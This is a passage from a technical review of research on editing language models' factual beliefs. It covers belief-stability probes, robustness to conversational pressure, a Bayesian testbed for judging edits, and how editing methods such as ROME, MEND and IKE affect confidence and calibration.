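The second probe's number for "Given x, P" differs from an ordinary conditional probability even when it is perfectly coherent. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to P and a 60% probability to x not being false, and treats the two claims as independent. Its probability for P given x should then be 90%. But the conditional is true only if P is true and x is not false, so doubt about x lowers the probe's number to 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%.

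Dies and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count against a belief, and they warn that the result is not a normalised conditional probability. They also tried a normalised alternative, in which they applied a probe with nine outputs to "x and P". They divided the probability that x is not false and P is true by the probability that x is not false and P is either true or false. With this method, most stability scores rose close to 1, and the differences between domains shrank. The two methods still ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81. But the second method gave different results when they reversed the order to "P and x", although the order shouldn't affect the probability that both are true.

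The training labels raise a deeper problem because they don't reflect whether one statement is evidence for another. The probe was trained on pairs of statements labelled by the truth rule, which depends only on whether each statement is true. For example, "Given that Surat is in India, Paris is in France" counts as true. A probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would give "true" for every true P combined with any x that is true or about an invented thing. If the first probe had also sorted every claim correctly, every belief would have a stability of exactly 1. The instability that Dies and colleagues measure therefore arises because the probes don't reproduce their labels perfectly. The imperfect fit may reflect something about the model, such as a weakly held fact that is harder to detect alongside unfamiliar statements, but it may also reflect the probe being less accurate on longer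 sentences.

The coherence results suggest the extra sentence has an effect of its own. Under the truth rule, adding "Given x" can raise the probability of "neither" by no more than the probability that x is false. The measured rise exceeded this limit in at least two thirds of the pairs for every combination of model and domain, and in more than 90% for many combinations. Dies and colleagues suggest this could happen because x comes first in the text and so affects the activations from which the probe reads P.

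Earlier work on truth probes found the same sensitivity. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed supporting and contradicting sentences before a claim and measured how probes responded. The probes generally took account of relevant context, but their outputs often shifted with context that should have made no difference. But they also report evidence that the directions these probes find causally affect the inferences a model draws from its context. So a reading of "Given x, P" probably reflects some conditional credence as well as the effect of x simply appearing first, and nobody has yet separated the two. Comparing the effects of claims that are evidence for or against P with those of irrelevant claims of the same length and familiarity might separate them.

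### Stability under conversational pressure

A measure can still be useful when its interpretation is uncertain, if it predicts something independent. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs into pairs with nearly equal probabilities but different stabilities. They asked the model whether each claim was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each challenge, they recorded the token probability of the model's original answer, divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". The behavioural movement of a belief is the average size of the three successive changes in this value. If it went from 0.95 to 0.80, then to 0.85 and 0.70, the movement would be (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.12.

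The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The differences were mostly small, with medians of 1.1 percentage points for cities, 2.6 for drugs and 2.2 for words. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 combinations, lay entirely above zero in 11 and lay entirely below zero in one. The 36 results share claims and come from related models, so they provide less evidence than 36 separate experiments would. With the normalised method, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 26 of the 36 combinations.

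The challenges contain no information about the claim, so the test measures resistance to pressure rather than response to evidence. The movement score also counts a rise in support for the original answer the same as a fall. The probes are applied to each claim only outside the conversation, so they don't show whether the internal reading moves too. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on the first exchange of a conversation, then froze it and used it on the rest. On Qwen2.5-7B, which Dies and colleagues also tested, the frozen probe's reading moved with the answer that the model kept after the user replied. If this is common, a probe reading taken before a conversation may not describe the model's state after someone objects.

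### Confident answers with weak neighbours

Relying on the model's answers alone avoids the problems with probes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. After they showed the model a conversation in which several other AI systems gave the same plausible but wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Perfect agreement between repeated answers, which many researchers take as a sign of confidence, did not guarantee that the model would keep to them.

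Xu and colleagues suspected that the fragile answers were isolated facts without much related knowledge around them. They built a set of 2,000 questions, each with about eight neighbouring questions on average. These ask about properties of the correct answer or consequences of it, or require the model to pick it out from similar names. The neighbour-consistency score is

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

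where p is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the same frequencies for its m neighbours. For a model that always gets the main question right, four neighbours at 0.9 produce a score of 0.9. If the neighbours are at 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 0.53. The multiplication makes one bad neighbour count heavily.

One of their cases shows why a neighbouring belief might matter. The model consistently named Belfast as the city in Waldo County, Maine, where a certain railway began, but when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. When a misleading passage then stated that Burnham Junction is in Waldo County, the model switched its answer to Burnham Junction. Its original answer was right, but it lacked a fact that would have helped it keep that answer.

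Xu and colleagues took the questions that each model had always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. When the interference came from a single simulated participant, accuracy fell by 11.3% to 18.7% on the high-scoring questions, depending on the model, and by 22.6% to 28.8% on the low-scoring ones. As in the experiment by Dies and colleagues, a measure based on more than the claim itself predicted differences that confidence alone did not.

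The high-scoring questions were also easier and about better-known facts. A language model rated how widely known each fact is from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for the high-scoring questions and about 4 for the low-scoring ones. Perhaps models' answers about well-known facts are more stable because training repeated those facts more often, and the neighbours only reflect that repetition. Familiarity could also explain some of the agreement between models' residuals in the study by Dies and colleagues.

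Xu and colleagues tried to produce robustness directly. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had got wrong, then trained it to keep its distribution of answers the same when unrelated or loosely related text preceded the question. Accuracy under this interference averaged 60.6%, against 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They acknowledge that the same training could protect a false claim from correction. This is a serious concern for anyone editing a model's beliefs, because the evidence rarely supports a belief that nothing can change.

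### What the edit target leaves out

An editor who specified both a probability of 70% and a stability of 0.9 still wouldn't have specified how the belief should respond to a particular claim. The stability score weights every claim x equally, and a model in these experiments had more than a thousand of them. If the retraction of the newspaper report were one of 1,200 claims, a belief that collapsed after the retraction and one that didn't change would differ in stability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A higher score isn't always better, either. Dies and colleagues point out that a wrong answer that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable, and they advise against trying to maximise the score.

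The editor would instead have to specify which information should change the credence and by how much. For the museum's painting, the target might be 70% now and 25% after a retraction. For the train, it might be 70% now and 69% after one late arrival. Irrelevant text should leave both at 70%, and so should a user who merely expresses doubt.

These numbers constrain each other. If there is a 10% chance that the newspaper will retract its report, the credence in the sale must satisfy

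0.70 = 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × Pr(sold | no retraction),

so the credence if no retraction comes has to be 75%. An editor who asked for 70% in that case too would be asking for an incoherent set of beliefs. Listing every conditional credence by hand would also soon become impractical, since ten yes-or-no pieces of evidence can combine in 1,024 ways. A workable edit target would need a probability model of the claim and its evidence, from which the editor could calculate each of these numbers.

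## Editing a model against exact Bayesian probabilities

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate exactly how an edit should change every related credence, because nobody has a probability model of the real world that would allow this. They trained a small language model on text about the artificial world, edited the model, and compared its probabilities with the correct ones.

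In all-or-nothing theories of belief revision, such as the AGM theory that *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) surveys, a person either believes a claim or doesn't. To revise their beliefs, they give up whatever conflicts with the new claim, then add the claim and its logical consequences. In Bayesian theories, a person has a credence in every claim, and new evidence raises or lowers it by an amount that depends on their earlier credences. Hase and colleagues chose a Bayesian theory as their standard because only a Bayesian theory can show that an edit moved a credence too far.

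### A world built from Wikidata

Every basic sentence in the artificial world is a triple, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT School of Architecture". Hase and colleagues took these from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They arranged ten relations in five pairs, so that an "upstream" property affects how likely a "downstream" one is. For example, a person's place of education affects their occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. They based the strengths of these dependencies on frequencies in Wikidata, adjusted so that the most common outcome has a probability of at least 60%.

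The text is deliberately noisy. For each subject and relation, the researchers generated ten sentences by drawing the object at random, with the most probable object appearing in at least six. For example, Arthur Green might attend the GT School of Architecture in eight sentences and another school in two. They also generated sentences that describe such claims as true or false, and others that combine claims with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus has 204 million tokens and covers 100,000 facts about 47,000 subjects.

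The language model has 83 million parameters and uses a scaled-down version of Mistral 7B's architecture. After five passes through the corpus, it completed more than 90% of the facts with the right object. The corpus was its only training data, so Hase and colleagues knew all the evidence behind its answers.

### An edit as a number of observations

The Bayesian model learns from the same corpus by counting. It is a Categorical-Dirichlet model. "Categorical" means that each sentence about a subject and relation picks one object from a list, with fixed but unknown probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution describes the uncertainty about those probabilities before any sentences have been counted, and Hase and colleagues chose the version that treats every possible set of probabilities as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

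P(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / (K + N),

where K is the number of possible objects, n_o is the number of sentences that give object o, and N is the total number of sentences about that subject and relation. In effect, every object starts with one imaginary observation.

An edit request counts as further observations of the new object o*. If its weight is w, the posterior becomes

P(o* | s, r, edit) = (1 + n_o* + w) / (K + N + w).

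For example, suppose a woman could have studied at any of ten universities, and that 18 sentences name university A and two name university B. The probability of B is (1 + 2)/(10 + 20) = 3/30, or 0.1. Adding 60 more sentences that name B raises it to 63/90, or 0.7, and adding 510 instead raises it to 513/540, or 0.95. An edit to 70% is therefore equivalent here to adding 60 sentences that name B. The formula also determines how the other 30% is divided, which ROME's objective does not. A gets 21%, and the other eight universities share 9%.

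To find the weight for a target probability t, one can rearrange the formula:

w = (t(K + N) − (1 + n_o*)) / (1 − t).

Editing a well-documented fact takes more observations. If 180 sentences named A and 20 named B, raising B to 70% would take 420 further observations. The resulting belief would also be more stable. Ten more sentences naming A would lower it only to 69%, but would lower the belief in the original example from 70% to 63%.

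This arithmetic treats each sentence as a separate observation. If sixty newspapers copied one agency report, their articles wouldn't count as sixty observations, so anyone applying the scheme to real evidence would have to choose the weight by judgement.

For a downstream fact, the Bayesian model averages over the possible upstream facts:

P(o_d | s, r_d) = Σ P(o_d | r_d, r_u, o_u) × P(o_u | s, r_u).

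The subscripts d and u stand for downstream and upstream, and the sum runs over every possible upstream object o_u. If the downstream fact is a person's occupation and the upstream fact is their school, the first factor is how common that occupation is among people who attended a given school, and the second is the probability that this person attended that school. The Bayesian model estimates the first factor by pooling sentences about everyone. If 80% of the sentences about a man's education name Harvard and 20% name Yale, the model counts 80% of the evidence about his occupation towards Harvard and 20% towards Yale.

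To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose 70% of A's graduates are film producers and 10% are politicians. At B, 20% are producers and 60% are politicians. At each of the other universities, 20% are producers and 20% are politicians.

| Further observations of B | P(A) | P(B) | P(producer) | P(politician) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
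| 510 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

After 510 further observations, the woman almost certainly attended B, but the probability that she is a politician is only 58%. An edit that makes one claim nearly certain can therefore require changes to related beliefs that leave them quite uncertain, and the testbed can measure whether the language model makes those changes.

### What the edits changed

Hase and colleagues tested 5,000 edit requests, about half of which contradicted the training text. For the results they report, they gave each request the smallest weight that brought the posterior to at least 0.95. They edited the language model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small addition to a weight matrix. They restricted this addition to rank one, which makes the edit very similar to ROME's.

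The edit consisted of 40 training steps that raised the probability of the new object after the subject and relation. The training objective did not include the weight of the evidence, which the researchers used only afterwards to calculate what the probabilities should have been.

The table gives their main results. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the language model's top answer matches the Bayesian model's, and error is the average absolute difference between their probabilities. Both are measured against the original Bayesian probabilities before the edit and against the updated ones after it.

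| Claim tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Possible downstream fact | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Downstream fact whose answer should change | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Different relation, different subject | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

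On the usual tests, these edits succeeded every time and hardly affected other subjects. The error on the edited fact also fell from 0.23 to 0.05, but this is little evidence of the editor's precision. An edit that pushed every answer to nearly 100% would also miss a target of 95% by about 0.05, but it would miss a target of 70% by about 0.30.

The downstream facts are the more informative part of the test. In one case, the researchers changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. In this artificial world, that should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this change. Across all requests that should have changed a downstream answer, the model's accuracy on that answer fell from 97% to 1%.

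The correct answer changed, and the model probably kept its old one in most cases, so that fall doesn't mean that the edits destroyed what the model had learned about occupations. A conventional locality test might even have counted the unchanged answers as successes, because a change of university doesn't logically imply a change of occupation.

The language model also did not reliably judge the edited sentences true, even when it could complete them with the new object, such as San Salvador University. Hase and colleagues compared the probability of the new object with the probability of "true" after the whole sentence, and the average gap grew from 0.40 to 0.52. If the edits brought the new object's probability close to 100%, the probability of "true" averaged only about 48%. Anthropic reported the same separation between recalling a fact and judging it true in Claude, a much larger model.

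Correcting real mistakes had the same side effect. On facts that the language model had failed to learn in training, editing raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the gap between the model's probability of completing the sentence and its probability of calling the sentence true grew from 0.33 to 0.54.

Some of the incoherence predated the editing. The probabilities of "true" for a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but the total was off by an average of 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, to explain why this matters. Someone whose credences in a claim and its negation added up to 1.22 would be willing to pay a total of $122 for a bet on each, but exactly one bet would pay out, returning $100.

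### Is the edit or the model at fault?

Some possible explanations for the downstream failure have little to do with editing. The corpus states each person's occupation in about ten sentences, so a model could memorise these and score 97% before the edit without learning that education affects occupation. In that case, no change to a person's university could have had the right effect. Testing the unedited model on people whose education appears in the corpus but whose occupation doesn't would show whether it had learned the dependency.

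The Bayesian answer is also open to question. Its formula uses sentences about Coates's occupation only as evidence about what graduates of her university tend to do. This suits the artificial world, where each sentence about a person's occupation is a fresh draw from a distribution that depends on education. In ordinary life, someone who had read ten times that Coates was a producer would be right to keep believing it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. A language model that treated her occupation as a settled fact about her would fail this test for a sensible reason.

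The choice of prior may also explain part of the error of about 0.24 on facts that the edits left alone. In the example with ten universities, 90% of the sentences name A, but the Bayesian model gives A only 63% because it starts with one imaginary observation of each university. Next-token prediction rewards a language model for reproducing the frequencies in its training text. A model that did this perfectly would give A 90%, and its measured error would be 0.27.

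Hase and colleagues partly blame the editing method. They see no reason why a few training steps on one completion should amount to rational revision, since a model trained on a fixed body of text never has to revise anything. However, they mention some evidence that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small T5 language models on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations that work like "less than" and "greater than". They measured a model's credence by hiding the relation in a sentence and reading the probability the model gave to each possibility. These credences were inconsistent after the initial training, but became more coherent when the models were trained further on text they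 had generated to express their current beliefs. When new evidence arrived, continuing this self-training adjusted related credences roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Without it, the models no longer kept their beliefs coherent as they learned. A simple ordering is much easier to keep consistent than a world of people and occupations, but the result suggests that when a fact is edited, the model may need training on the consequences of the new fact as well as on the fact itself.

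Hase and colleagues tested only one tiny language model, one editing method and one Bayesian model, and they acknowledge that edits to a larger language model might generalise better. A different Bayesian model could infer which relations depend on which, or use evidence about Harvard graduates in its estimates for Yale, and either change would produce different target probabilities. Because every reported edit had a target of at least 0.95, the experiment is a better test of whether edits have the right graded consequences than of whether an editor can reach an intermediate target. The testbed could measure whether an editor can do this, since a smaller weight would produce a target of 70%, but the editing method would need to take the weight into account.

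### Tests on larger models

Later work has edited larger models to match chosen distributions of answers, but these distributions are not Bayesian posteriors. Qiu and colleagues edited three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to match the distribution of people's votes on everyday questions with several reasonable answers. On a scale where 1 is an exact match with the votes, the edited models scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on the edited questions and between 0.70 and 0.73 on rewordings. On similar questions with different vote distributions, they scored between 0.47 and 0.52, compared with at most 0.17 for the unedited models.

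So an editor can bring models of this size close to a target other than near certainty, at least for the exact question it edits. But a vote share is the fraction of people who gave an answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is true. The experiment also doesn't show whether changing one credence would lead to the right changes in others, because the answers to the similar questions didn't follow from the edit.

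Other researchers have tested the consequences of new information without exact posteriors. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) uses logical rules to find related facts that an edit should affect. *AGM-Bench* tests seven frontier models against all-or-nothing standards of revision, using reasoning scenarios instead of edits. The models usually accepted the new claim and stayed consistent, but they often gave up beliefs that it didn't affect. The model in the artificial world made the opposite error, keeping downstream beliefs it should have changed. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compare models of up to 70 billion parameters with Bayesian posteriors, but they supply the evidence in the prompt instead of editing the weights.

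### Why a real model has no single correct posterior

Repeating the experiment on an ordinary language model would take more than scaling it up, because the right response to evidence depends on what else the model believes. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of background beliefs and illustrate it with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green apple is a non-black thing that isn't a raven, so it seems to be evidence about the colour of ravens, which is absurd at first sight.

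How much a green apple supports the claim that all ravens are black depends on how many objects remain unobserved. Suppose someone has seen every object except one, and all the ravens were black. If the last object is a green apple, they can be certain that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remained instead, the apple would hardly matter. Two people who disagree about the number of objects can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

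Even a direct observation of ravens doesn't have a fixed effect on credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who sees a hundred black ravens and wonders whether the next will be black too. Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine whether their credence should rise or fall, which depends on their prior, the credences they had before the observations. Some Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Others also require it to be unbiased, which they take to mean spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

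Hase and colleagues avoid this dispute by choosing the prior themselves, but their choice affects the answer. For example, three people might consider the ten universities with priors that differ only in strength. One starts with 0.1 imaginary observations for each university, another with 1 and the third with 10. After reading the same 20 sentences, 18 naming A and two naming B, all three have a credence of exactly 10% in B, since 2.1/21, 3/30 and 12/120 are equal. If they then read another 60 sentences that name B and follow Bayes' rule exactly, their credences rise to 77%, 70% and 40%.

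An editor who measured only the starting credence of 10% couldn't tell which of these three posteriors to aim for. They would also need to know how readily the model's credence moves, and Hase and colleagues suggest looking for relevant background beliefs with prompts or probes. Researchers use the same imperfect methods to read the belief being edited, and many background beliefs could matter for a single edit.

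Asking people for the right posterior would not solve the problem. Hase and colleagues point out that experts can reasonably disagree about how likely one fact makes another, and that their answers may fall into two groups. If half said 10% and half said 90%, the average of 50% would represent nobody's view. Some edits also leave several possibilities open, with no agreed way to choose between them. If a reliable source reported that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country.

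One can test a model for coherence without choosing a correct prior. Betz and Richardson compare a model's credences before and after it receives evidence, and check whether the change follows Bayes' rule. A model with foolish but coherent beliefs would pass, so this is a weaker standard than matching an exact posterior, but it takes the model's own prior credences into account. In the universities example, one could ask each person beforehand how likely B would be if another 60 sentences named it. Each person's answer, whether 77%, 70% or 40%, would be the right target for that person.

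## How an edit changes confidence in the edited fact

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that most successful edits left the model underconfident in the new answer, even though standard edits push that answer's probability towards 1. The model's accuracy in giving the new answer was higher than its average confidence, especially when the researchers reworded the question.

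Researchers edited ten open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, five base models and the chat version of each, on two datasets of facts. One edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship from the United States to Syria. After the edit, they gave the model the original prompt, "The name of the country of citizenship of Leonardo DiCaprio is", and a paraphrase, "Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship is known as". They counted "Syria" as the correct answer to both. They measured the model's confidence in an answer as the product of the answer's token probabilities.

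They compared three editing methods. ROME changes one weight matrix so that the subject retrieves a vector tuned to produce the new answer. MEND starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to learn the new fact. The gradient has millions of entries, so MEND writes it as a product of much smaller matrices. Small networks, trained in advance, then convert it into a weight change that should leave other facts alone. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, along with examples of how to use such facts, and leaves the weights unchanged.

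### A calibration score with a sign

Expected calibration error can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Hasegawa and colleagues also report a miscalibration score (MCS), which keeps the sign of each gap:

MCS = Σ (group size / total) × (average confidence − accuracy).

A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. If an edited model gives the new answer 95% of the time with an average probability of 0.80, its score is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15.

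The grouping does not affect MCS. Weighting each group's average by its size and adding the results gives the overall average, so MCS equals average confidence minus overall accuracy. Overconfidence in some groups therefore cancels underconfidence in others. In the earlier example of 100 answers in three groups, the expected calibration error was 0.09, but MCS would be only +0.01, because average confidence was 0.76 and 75 answers were right.

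Adding MCS to the accuracy therefore gives the average confidence. The table shows the average confidence calculated this way for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, on counterfactual edits from Wikidata.

| Model | Original: accuracy | Original: confidence | Original: MCS | Paraphrase: accuracy | Paraphrase: confidence | Paraphrase: MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.277 | 0.272 | −0.005 | 0.205 | 0.243 | +0.038 |
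| ROME | 0.988 | 0.925 | −0.063 | 0.642 | 0.556 | −0.086 |
| MEND | 0.621 | 0.695 | +0.074 | 0.329 | 0.523 | +0.194 |
| IKE | 0.997 | 0.979 | −0.018 | 0.694 | 0.536 | −0.158 |

ROME and IKE lowered the score fairly consistently. On paraphrases from this dataset, ROME lowered it in all ten models and left nine underconfident, while IKE lowered it in nine and left eight underconfident. On the other dataset, ZsRE, each method lowered the score in nine of the ten models.

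MEND was less successful on the Wikidata edits. Its accuracy on paraphrases was below 50% in every model, and it left most models overconfident. It worked better on ZsRE, where it left eight of the ten models underconfident. Hasegawa and colleagues conclude that only successful edits shift models towards underconfidence.

One possible reason is that an edit succeeds once the new answer is more probable than every alternative, so its probability need not keep up with the accuracy. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how narrow the new answer's lead can be when the new fact is in the prompt. The paper reports logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If two answers' logits differ by d, the more probable answer is exp(d) times as probable as the other.

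In one case, the prompt given to Llama 2 7B's chat version contained the false claim that the United Kingdom's official language is Italian. The logit for "Italian" rose from 10.461 to 20.179, while the logit for "English" fell only from 20.219 to 19.875. "Italian" therefore led by 0.304, which gives it about 58% of the probability that the two answers share. In another case, the prompt stated that France's official language is English, but "French" still led by 0.516, so "English" had about 37% of the two answers' probability. An accuracy test counts the first edit as a complete success and the second as a complete failure. A hundred edits like the first would have an accuracy of 100%, a confidence of at most 58% and an MCS of −0.42 or lower.

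### Underconfident by what standard?

Accuracy in this study means agreement with the inserted answers, which are false, so calling the edited models "underconfident" does not mean they ought to be surer. On the original prompts, the ROME-edited model in the table gave the inserted answer 98.8% of the time, so at most 1.2% of its answers could have been true. Its average confidence was 92.5%. If accuracy were measured against the real world, its MCS would be at least +0.91.

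If an edit corrected a real error, the inserted answer would be true and this objection would not apply. The score would still be the wrong test when the target is an intermediate probability. Suppose someone wanted a model to give each of 100 new claims a probability of 70%, and the edits achieved exactly that. The new answer would be the model's top choice all 100 times, so its accuracy would be 100% and its MCS would be −0.30, which would indicate serious underconfidence even though every edit had hit its target.

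The comparison with the unedited models is also uneven, because Hasegawa and colleagues score those models on the old answers. Qwen2.5 7B got none of them right on either dataset. It presumably knew some of these facts, so its answers may have been in a form that the scoring didn't accept. MCS can't be negative when accuracy is zero, or positive when accuracy is 100%, so part of the shift towards underconfidence may simply come from accuracy moving from one extreme towards the other.

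All three edited versions in the table had a similar average confidence on paraphrases, between 52% and 56%, but their MCS ranged from +0.194 to −0.158 because their accuracies differed so much. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, ROME raised accuracy on paraphrases from 25% to 69% and confidence from 13% to 55%, so MCS barely changed, from −0.123 to −0.143.

Answer length may also contribute. If each token of a four-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.66.

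It may be fairer to compare edited facts with facts the model learned in training. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* with three methods related to ROME. EMMET edits many facts at once, MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to protect existing knowledge. Unedited Llama 3 8B recalled facts it knew with an average probability of 49%. Edited facts averaged 99% with EMMET, 77% with MEMIT and 75% with AlphaEdit.

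By that standard, the edited facts had too much probability. If the unedited model's top answer was right for every fact it knew, its MCS on those facts would be about −0.5, lower than any score that Hasegawa and colleagues report for an edited model. Language models may normally be underconfident, in their sense, when recalling facts.

Gupta and colleagues also tried ending the search for each edit as soon as the new answer became the most probable in every context used for the edit. Its average probability fell to 61% with EMMET, 41% with MEMIT and 33% with AlphaEdit. This confirms that the stopping rule strongly affects an edited model's confidence. But a rule based on rank doesn't set a particular probability, and the averages ranged from 14% to 61% across the three models they tested.

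### High confidence where the answer is wrong

Zhang and colleagues call the opposite problem *editing overfit*, in which the new object becomes too probable on questions that merely involve the subject or the relation. It occurs on their question about which college Microsoft's founder attended, and on simpler questions too.

ROME edits to GPT-J raised the average probability of the new object from 0.63% to 54.15% on questions that keep the subject of the edit but ask about something else, such as "When was Microsoft founded?" The average probability of the correct answer to these questions fell from 6.95% to 1.80%. On questions that keep the relation but change the subject, such as "Who is the founder of Amazon?", the new object's probability rose only from 0.31% to 2.51%.

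This difference fits the way ROME works, since any prompt that mentions Microsoft can retrieve the new vector, whatever the question is. MEND adjusts the model's response to the whole prompt, and its errors were closer in size, at 12.09% when only the subject matched and 13.33% when only the relation matched.

Overfitting and underconfidence can occur in the same edited model because they concern different prompts. Both studies used Llama 2 7B with ROME edits. Hasegawa and colleagues found that the edited model's confidence on paraphrases averaged about 43%, while its accuracy was 53%. Zhang and colleagues found that it gave the new object a probability of 22% on other questions about the same subject, up from less than 1% before editing. The datasets differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that the edits gave the new answer too little probability on some wordings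 of the claim, at least for an editor who wanted the model to accept the claim, and too much on questions where that answer couldn't be correct.

Making the edit stronger or weaker doesn't solve this, because reducing one error increases the other. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, writing the same ROME edit into six layers of GPT-J instead of one raised accuracy on reworded questions about the edited fact from 79.7% to 91.6% in one test. But locality on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, which the paper attributes to an overly strong signal from the edit drowning out other information. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they allowed fine-tuning to make larger changes to the weights.

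When Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases of the claim to MEMIT's training prompts, overfitting got worse, perhaps because the model learned to produce the new object however the question was phrased. Adding other facts about the same subject reduced it.

The *Learn the Inference* method gives the unedited model a prompt that begins with "Imagine that" and the new fact, and records its probabilities for the next token. It then adds a KL divergence term to the editing loss to bring the edited model closer to those probabilities without the "Imagine that" sentence. Another term does the same for the model's internal representation of the subject. With ROME on GPT-J, this reduced the new object's probability on other questions about the subject from 54.15% to 10.18%, while success on paraphrases fell only from 99.27% to 96.27%.

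Unlike ROME's loss, this one includes a whole probability distribution as a target for the edited prompt. ROME's KL term applies only to a separate prompt about what the subject is. If the unedited model gives the new answer a probability of 58% after reading the fact, the term that Zhang and colleagues add is smallest when the edited model also gives it 58%. The loss still includes the usual term that pushes the new answer towards certainty, so the edited model may not end up at 58%. That figure would also reflect how the model reacts to "Imagine that" rather than the strength of any evidence. One could replace the phrase with a description of the actual evidence, such as a newspaper report, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try this.

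### What a bare triple leaves open

Some of the uncertainty after an edit may come from the request itself. *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a triple leaves it unclear which of the model's other beliefs should still hold. Suppose an edit makes the footballer Lionel Messi a Dutch citizen, and someone then asks where he was born. The model should answer "Argentina" if it keeps its belief that he was born there, but "the Netherlands" if it relies on the belief that Dutch citizens are born in the Netherlands. Liu and colleagues use the term *deduction anchor* for the beliefs that stay fixed while one works out the consequences of an edit.

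The anchor is the set of beliefs that stay fixed during an edit. Two simple ways of choosing it fail. If no beliefs stay fixed, the edit has no consequences beyond rewordings of itself. If every belief that the edit doesn't directly contradict stays fixed, the result can be inconsistent. For example, the edit "Messi is Dutch" doesn't directly contradict "Messi was born in Argentina" or "all Dutch citizens were born in the Netherlands", but the three can't all be true.

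In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. A language model can't assign high probability to every answer, since the probabilities of rival answers to a prompt can't add up to more than 1. Liu and colleagues therefore predict that it will respond to a contradiction by splitting its probability between "Argentina" and "the Netherlands", with less confidence in either.

They tested this prediction by putting edits in the prompt instead of changing weights. The prompt stated that one city is near another city in a different country, then asked which country the first city is in. In three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the probability of the most likely answer fell. The drop seemed to be larger in the models that reason better, as one would expect if the models were detecting the conflict.

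Liu and colleagues propose replacing the triple with a description of an event. For Messi, the description might be that he moved to the Netherlands in 2024, applied for citizenship and received it, which doesn't change his birthplace. They used GPT-3.5 to write such descriptions for about 15,000 CounterFact edits, then compared three chat models' confidence in their answers when the prompt contained the description and when it contained only the bare fact. Confidence was higher with the description in about 80% to 86% of cases.

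That comparison favours the descriptions because GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from them, and a model is bound to be more confident in an answer it can read in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues used questions generated only from the triples, the effect remained but was much weaker. The models were more confident with the description in 54% to 65% of cases and with the bare fact in 19% to 35%.

The loss of certainty that Liu and colleagues treat as a flaw may be the right response to a bare triple. Someone who learns only that Messi is a Dutch citizen might think it 90% likely that he changed his citizenship and 10% likely that the usual account of his birth is wrong. Their credence that he was born in Argentina should then fall to about 90%. If they later read about his application for Dutch citizenship, it should rise again. The event description contains evidence that the triple lacks,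 so a model that becomes surer after reading it may be responding to that evidence.

Getting the description into the weights is harder. Liu and colleagues broke each event into triples and applied ROME to them, but this barely changed the factual consistency of Llama 2 7B's answers. In text-completion tests with one event at a time, the consistency score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.324 before editing and 0.331 after. Putting the description in the prompt instead raised it to 0.726. Their own method, which fine-tunes the model on questions and answers the model generated from the event, reached 0.512.

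### Confidence after further edits

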